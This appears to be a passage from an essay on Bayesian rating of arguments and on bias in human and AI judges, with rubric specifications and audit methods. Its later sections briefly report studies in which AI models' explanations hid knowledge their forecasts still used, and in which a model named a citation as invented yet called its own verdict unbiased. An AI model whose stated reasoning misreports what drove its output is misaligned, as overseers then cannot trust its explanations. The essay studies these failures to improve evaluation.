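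The presumption does rule out using the charge itself as evidence. Prosecutors usually charge people because of evidence that the jury is about to hear, so a juror who started at 0.9 because 90% of defendants were guilty would count much of that evidence twice. There is also a moral reason to assign a lower prior. Thompson cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who argues that criminal courts should keep the risk of convicting innocent people low even if this makes overall results somewhat worse.

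Judges may also tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard, such as evidence of a witness's bad character. Suppose a juror thinks a witness is 90% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable witness would give the same testimony half the time, whether or not it was true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The juror then learns that the witness has committed fraud, and her trust drops to 50%, which lowers the ratio to 0.75/0.25 = 3. If her prior for the claim was 0.2, her posterior is now 0.43. To disregard the fraud as instructed, she would have to reason as if her posterior were 0.83.

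*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) considered whether people can do this. If people treat rules of evidence like the rules of discussion in pragma-dialectics, a rule-breaking attack on a witness shouldn't change their beliefs. If they reason as Bayesians, it should do so whenever the witness's character bears on the truth of the testimony. The experiment, described earlier, showed that relevance mattered a great deal. Bhatia and Oaksford explained the results with what they call a Bayesian congruent prior model.

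They concluded that people are very unlikely to be able to switch off this sensitivity in court, but they were extrapolating from everyday arguments to jurors who are trying to follow a judge's instructions. Jurors may also miss other weaknesses in evidence. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues found in *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data* that people had trouble telling good evidence from bad and gave similar weight even to flimsy kinds.

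Withholding information is therefore safer than asking people to ignore it. If an AI judge has already seen the information, developers can rerun the judge in a new conversation that leaves it out.

### What carries over to rating arguments

The test of relevance also applies to arguments. When Ben rates how well an argument supports its conclusion, he may use his belief that a drug's harm takes years to appear, but not his low opinion of the drug.

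The evaluator can also borrow the practice of recording a judgment early. Before he sees a trial's result, he can read its design and write down how often safe and unsafe drugs would pass it. If he later changes these figures, he will have to explain what he noticed. Early recording is difficult when an argument opens with its conclusion, unless someone hides the conclusion from him.

But forensic examiners can ignore a confession only because someone else will take it into account. If Ben rates the argument and also decides whether patients should get the drug, leaving his prior out of both tasks would waste what he knows about similar drugs. He should first record how strongly the argument supports its conclusion, then combine that with his prior to make the decision.

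If someone else makes the decision, they need to know whether Ben has given them a likelihood ratio or a posterior. Suppose a committee starts with Ben's prior of 0.1 and asks three raters who share it to assess one trial each. The trials are independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the raters report these ratios, the committee should reach a probability of 0.88. If they instead report their posterior odds of 4 to 9 and the committee mistakes these for likelihood ratios, it will count the prior four times and reach about 0.01.

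## How should a rubric state which beliefs count?

The committee would have avoided that mistake if its instructions had specified which number raters should report. The best-known schemes for rating arguments list the qualities of a good argument but leave raters to decide whether their opinion of the conclusion counts towards each one.

### What existing schemes leave open

The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair introduced the criteria of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency in a popular 1977 textbook. Blair later argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the three criteria still have a place, "but in much-modified roles".

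Relevance is the easiest criterion for raters to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a premise is relevant if it provides any support, which in Bayesian terms means a likelihood ratio above 1. Sufficiency, unlike relevance, depends on the prior, which is why Ada needed a ratio above 1 to accept the claim and Ben needed one above 9.

Acceptability is harder, because a premise has to be acceptable to someone. The philosopher Trudy Govier requires premises that the argument's audience can reasonably accept, whereas a rival view that Allen (2013) discusses requires true premises. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a chapter written in 1985, defends the first view. What an audience ought to accept depends on what it already knows and can differ from what it does accept. Under this view, Ben would have to judge a leaflet for patients by what patients can reasonably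 believe, even if he knows more. The audience's opinion of the conclusion also matters, because it can make an argument circular for that audience.

Researchers who build software to rate arguments often use a longer scheme. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combined theories of logic, rhetoric and debate into 15 dimensions, including overall quality. "Local" dimensions concern a single argument, and "global" ones concern its place in a discussion. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) still repeats some of the 2017 definitions word for word.

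| Dimension | Requirement | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local acceptability | The premise is rationally worthy of belief. | Whether an incredible conclusion counts against the premise |
| Local sufficiency | The premises make it rational to draw the conclusion. | How probable the conclusion was beforehand |
| Effectiveness | The text persuades its audience or confirms their agreement. | What the audience believed beforehand |
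| Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments and their wording. | How far raters should set aside their own beliefs |
| Global sufficiency | The text rebuts the objections that its author could anticipate. | How serious each objection is |

Wachsmuth and colleagues knew that many of these ratings depend on "preconceived opinions". They left "strength" out of the scheme because its definition was unclear. When three experts scored 304 texts from 1 to 3, all three agreed on local acceptability for 27% of the texts and on local sufficiency for 37%. Scores for cogency, which covers the three textbook criteria, correlated at 0.81 with scores for effectiveness. Cogent arguments may be more persuasive, but the experts may also have had trouble distinguishing cogency from effectiveness.

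Later versions changed where raters' beliefs can affect the score. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) simplified the definitions and told raters to assume that the reasons are true when judging sufficiency, which keeps doubts about the premises out of that score. But under the new wording, reasons are sufficient if "no other reason is necessary" to draw the conclusion, and Cleo, who starts at 0.9, hardly needs any reason to draw it. Global acceptability became a question about whether the reasons and conclusion together are believable, which lets raters mark an argument down just because they doubt its conclusion.

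*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) instead merged dimensions. Its raters scored 5,285 arguments only for overall quality, cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, and used the finer dimensions as guiding questions. A low cogency score could then mean that the rater doubted a premise, found the link between premises and conclusion weak, or rejected the conclusion.

### A specification for four tasks

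Rubric authors can close these gaps by asking one question at a time and listing the beliefs that may affect the answer.

| Task | Question for the judge | Beliefs to use | Beliefs to leave out | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | If every premise were true, could the conclusion still be false? | The meanings of the words and the rules of logic | Whether the premises or conclusion are true, and who is arguing | "Valid" or "invalid", with a counterexample if invalid |
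| Premise acceptability | How probable is each premise? | Evidence about the premise, including how reliable its source is | The prior for the conclusion, and how much the premise would prove | A probability for each premise |
| Support | How probable is the evidence in the premises if the conclusion is true, and if it is false? | How the evidence could have arisen, which alternatives are likely, and how the author selected it | The prior for the conclusion, and any hopes about it | Two probabilities and their ratio |
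| Probability of the conclusion | Given everything you know, how probable is the conclusion now? | Everything relevant, including the prior | Hopes, stakes, and a second use of anything already counted | A probability, with the prior beside it |

The table leaves the prior for the conclusion out of premise acceptability, and this choice is open to dispute. Someone who only wants to know whether the premises are true should take that prior into account, as Moore did with his pencil. The table leaves it out because people often use the premise scores to judge the conclusion, so including the prior would count it twice.

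Doubts about a source should count under only one heading. If the premise is "the trials found no side effects", Ben should count his distrust of the press office under premise acceptability, then judge support as if the premise were true. If the premise is "the press office announced clean trials", he may be certain this is true, and his distrust should lower the likelihood ratio instead.

The support question has two parts because judges seem to handle them better separately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that used a language model to rate how strongly each search result favoured an outcome. When the developers asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the model gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for an outcome counted against it. They got better results by asking in separate conversations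 how typical the evidence would be of each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a claim could be false in several ways, the rubric should also name the alternative to compare it with.

### One argument, four answers

The argument "Smith committed the burglary, because his shoes match the print at the scene" has good evidence and a false conclusion. Smith's shoes would certainly leave such a print, and so would the shoes of 1 in 500 other people. Cleo has seen the lab's report and is 99% sure of the match. She has also watched a clear video of another man, Jones, climbing through the window, so before considering the print, she puts the probability that Smith did it at one in a million.

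Under the specification, she should call the argument invalid, because an innocent person's shoes could match. She should give the premise a probability of 0.99 and the support a ratio of 500. The print raises her probability that Smith did it to only about 1 in 2,000.

The video doesn't affect her score for support, because it has no bearing on how common the shoes are. If she learned instead that 1 in 20 people in the town wore them, she should lower the ratio to 20.

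A second argument is "Jones committed the burglary, because he lives in the town." Everyone who could have done it lives there, so the ratio is 1, but Cleo is almost certain that Jones is guilty. If the rubric doesn't define "strength", raters who take it to mean support will rank the argument against Smith higher, while those who take it to mean the probability of the conclusion will rank the argument against Jones higher. Two raters might also give the argument against Smith a 0 for different reasons, one because it is invalid and the other because they believe Jones did it. A police chief who saw only the scores might wrongly blame the lab.

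*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes overall quality in the scheme of Wachsmuth and colleagues as a "subjective weighting" of the other 14 dimensions, so raters can reach the same overall score in different ways. *BiasScope* (2026) calls it "fallacy-oversight bias" when AI judges look only at whether the conclusion is correct and overlook fallacies in the reasoning. Such a judge would approve of the argument against Jones. Judging by the conclusion alone is a bias if the task is to rate support or validity, but close to the right approach if the task is to say who did it.

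### Combining the scores of several judges

When developers plan to combine scores from judges who each assess a different argument, they should ask each judge to rate support. For the committee's three trials, multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios of 4 gave a probability of 0.88. If developers instead multiply the judges' posterior odds of 4/9, without including a separate prior, they get odds of 64/729, a probability of 0.08. This is lower than the prior of 0.1, even though all three trials favour the claim, because the prior is counted three times. Averaging the three posteriors gives 0.31, the same probability as after one trial.

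Developers who already have judges' posteriors can recover the likelihood ratios by dividing each judge's posterior odds by that judge's prior odds, even when the priors differ.

When several judges rate the same argument, multiplying their ratios is wrong because it counts the same evidence more than once. The developers should average the ratios instead, and the geometric mean is a suitable average. If three judges give ratios of 2, 4 and 8, the product is 64, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 64, or 4.

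Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested a system that keeps the prior apart from the evidence. A model (or, where possible, historical data) first supplies a prior without looking at the evidence the system has collected. The model then sees one item of evidence at a time and labels how strongly it supports each possible answer. A formula turns the labels into likelihoods and combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule. On a set of tasks with known answers, the methods had these Brier scores, where lower is better:

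| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One overall judgment of all the evidence | 0.269 |
| One overall judgment, with the same prior supplied | 0.251 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.239 |
| LEAP | 0.206 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence from the same source | 0.230 |

The prior accounts for only part of the improvement, since LEAP still did better than an overall judgment that used the same prior. Without a prior, LEAP did worse than the overall judgment, so a system that collects ratings of support still needs a prior before it can make a decision. LEAP improved the Brier score for three of the five models compared and slightly worsened it for the other two.

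LEAP groups evidence because several web pages may repeat one report, and multiplying their ratios would count the report several times. Panels of judges have a similar problem. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a panel of AI judges failed to improve reliability because the votes weren't independent. Mixing models from different families did not by itself fix this when the judges shared a prompt.

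### How well do the repairs work?

The simplest repair is to tell judges to ignore their own view. This has disappointed with people: Evans and colleagues' stricter instructions about syllogisms still left a belief effect of about 50 percentage points. It helps some AI judges, but only partly. Lee and colleagues, who gave judges false reference answers, also tried a firmer instruction on GPT-4o. These are the gaps between its accuracy with true references and with false ones, in percentage points:

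| Questions | Random false answer, usual prompt | Random false answer, firmer prompt | Plausible false answer, usual prompt | Plausible false answer, firmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 37.3 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 48.7 | 34.1 | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| PopQA (mostly about people) | 27.1 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 32.8 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.4 |

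The instruction reduced the gap by 30% to 40% when the false answer was random, but by at most 14% when it was plausible. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped less on general knowledge and not at all on science. With the usual prompt, GPT-5's gap never exceeded 2.8 points, so choosing a better judge helped more than rewording the instruction.

Getting a model to ignore something it knows is harder still. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions that had already been settled. Some had been settled early enough that the models could have learned the answers in training, and others too recently. Even when told to use only knowledge from before 2023, the models did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and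 geopolitics.

A comparison between two models suggests that the older questions weren't simply easier. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September 2024. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When models trained to reason at length explained their forecasts, nearly 99% of the explanations contained no forbidden knowledge, yet those models had larger gaps than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

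A rubric can also warn judges about a specific bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added invented citations to wrong answers and asked three models to pick the right answer from a pair. They compared a warning given in advance with a second step in which the model looked for bias in its own verdict. The models chose correctly this often:

| Judge | No warning | Warning in advance | Reviewing its own verdict |
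|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased. The warning was less useful against a preference for long answers. It lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 75.4%, while self-review raised it to 91.6%.

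These judges were supposed to use their own knowledge, because they had to say which answer was true. The warning probably worked by making them trust that knowledge more and the citations less. A judge of support has to rely less on its prior beliefs, so this result doesn't show whether a warning would reduce their effect. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* doesn't show this either, since its reported gains of up to 11.5 percentage points come from strategies against biases such as a preference for longer answers or formatted text.

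Another possible fix is to assign every judge the same prior. Igoe and colleagues tested a prior of 0.5 with mixed results, but they measured forecasts, so their test doesn't show whether an assigned prior would make ratings of support more accurate. A rubric that asks only about support shouldn't need to assign a prior, because the answer doesn't depend on one.

Scoring each quality separately may stop an evaluator's opinion of one from affecting its scores for the others. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion for this reason, but gives no effect sizes. LEAP's results support rating pieces of evidence separately, though they measure accuracy rather than how much a model's beliefs affect its ratings.

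Judges can do some tasks without seeing the conclusion. A judge of validity can work with letters in place of words, and a judge of premise acceptability can see the premises alone. A judge of support has to know the claim, but not which side the author took. Given the finding "no side effects", it can estimate how often safe and unsafe drugs would produce that result. Hiding the author's side keeps the judge from rewarding an author for being on the right side, but a judge that is sure the drug is harmful may still skew its estimates. It would help if judges recorded their estimates before seeing the finding, as forensic examiners do.

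Some errors can cancel out when a panel's members lean in opposite directions. In Baccini and Hartmann's model, Ben and Cleo perceive ratios of 2.7 and 8 for trials with a true ratio of 4. The geometric mean of their ratings is about 4.6, whereas two raters like Cleo would average 8.

Real panels may not be as balanced as that. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose three judges to cover the political range of the models they had tried, from Grok 4.1 on the right to GPT-4.1-mini on the left. The judges agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a scale from −100 for right-wing to 100 for left-wing, they gave a right-wing text −62.3, a left-wing text 50.1 and a supposedly balanced one 15.5. Unless the balanced text really leaned left, the judges shared an error that measuring their agreement could not detect. The panel may also have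 lacked a right-leaning judge, since seven of the eight models in the study leaned left and Grok's average of −7.8 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

None of these experiments compared how much a judge's belief in a conclusion affected its rating of support before and after a repair. Anyone who relies on a repair therefore has to test it on their own judge and subject.

### An audit

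An auditor can do this by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the score changes as it should. Suppose a judge rates an argument that a drug is safe, based on trials with a ratio of 4. The correct result of each change depends on the task:

| Change | Validity | Premise acceptability | Support | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the drug with one that the judge thinks is probably harmful, keeping equally informative and credible trials | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
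| Replace "safe" with "unsafe" in the conclusion | Recheck the logic | Same | 4 becomes 1/4 | p becomes 1 − p |
| Reverse the order of several arguments | Same | Same | Same in total | Same at the end |
| State a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.1 | Same | Same | Same | Rises from 0.31 to 0.97 |

A judge that ignores the stated prior passes the last test when asked to rate support but fails it when asked for the probability of the conclusion. The second change catches judges that give every argument the same score, without requiring a second topic. The first change is still necessary to test beliefs from the judge's training, because a judge might correctly ignore a prior in the prompt and still let its own opinion of the drug affect the ratio. Mirrored political texts can serve the same purpose if the judge rates each piece of evidence separately.

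When the auditor reverses the order of arguments that aren't independent, such as six-month trials that would all miss slow harm, the auditor should check only the combined ratio, because each argument's own ratio can properly change with its position in the order.

When an AI judge compares two answers, the auditor can also reverse their order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from several MiniMax models. To separate the effect of order from random variation, the auditor should run the prompt twice without changing anything.

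The stated prior should be a base rate, such as "one in ten drugs of this family is safe". The false expert notes that Brown and colleagues showed to judges would be unsuitable, because a note about the particular work is testimony and can rationally change the probability of success. A base rate should change the probability by a known amount. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

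If the auditor plots the logarithm of a judge's posterior odds against the logarithm of the stated prior odds, the slope should be 1, and it should be 0 if the auditor plots the logarithm of the support rating instead. A rater who gave support ratings of 2.7, 4 and 8 for the same trials at priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would have a slope of about 0.25, which means that the log support rating rises by a quarter of any increase in the log prior odds.

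*BASIL* (2025) uses a check that leaves the argument unchanged. The researchers ask a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior, then compare that posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives. If a judge reports a prior of 0.1 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its posterior should be 0.31. An answer of 0.15 would show that the judge made an error in updating on the evidence. But the check can't detect a belief that has already distorted the two probabilities. If Ben perceives a ratio of 2.7 between them and reports a posterior of 0.23, his answers are consistent with Bayes' rule. The expected-update test has a similar weakness, because it can show that a judge's beliefs drift but not why.

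### Can a judge set its beliefs aside?

Judges may be unable to follow the specification. People kept using their beliefs when Evans and colleagues told them not to, and Li and colleagues found that models can't reliably act as if they had forgotten an outcome. If so, a list of forbidden beliefs might only teach judges to hide the influence of those beliefs, much as the models wrote explanations that showed no sign of the forbidden knowledge their forecasts still used.

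This is a strong objection to rubrics that rely on telling judges to be impartial, but the support question doesn't require a judge to forget anything. Ben can be sure that a drug is harmful and still say how often harmful drugs pass a six-month trial, just as Cleo can know that Jones is the burglar and still say how many people wear Smith's shoes. Both need to know how the evidence arises, but neither needs to use their opinion of the conclusion. GPT-5's results with false references suggest that some judges can do this kind of task, because comparing two answers doesn't require forgetting which is true.

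Beliefs can still distort the inputs, especially when a judge has little data and has to guess. Asking for the posterior as well won't solve this, since dividing a distorted posterior by the prior returns the distorted ratio. If the audit finds a large effect, developers can look for better data on how often each outcome produces the evidence, or choose another judge for that subject. If they can do neither, they should report the uncertainty. If they know only that the ratio is between Ben's 2.7 and Cleo's 8, someone who starts at 0.5 should end between 0.73 and 0.89.
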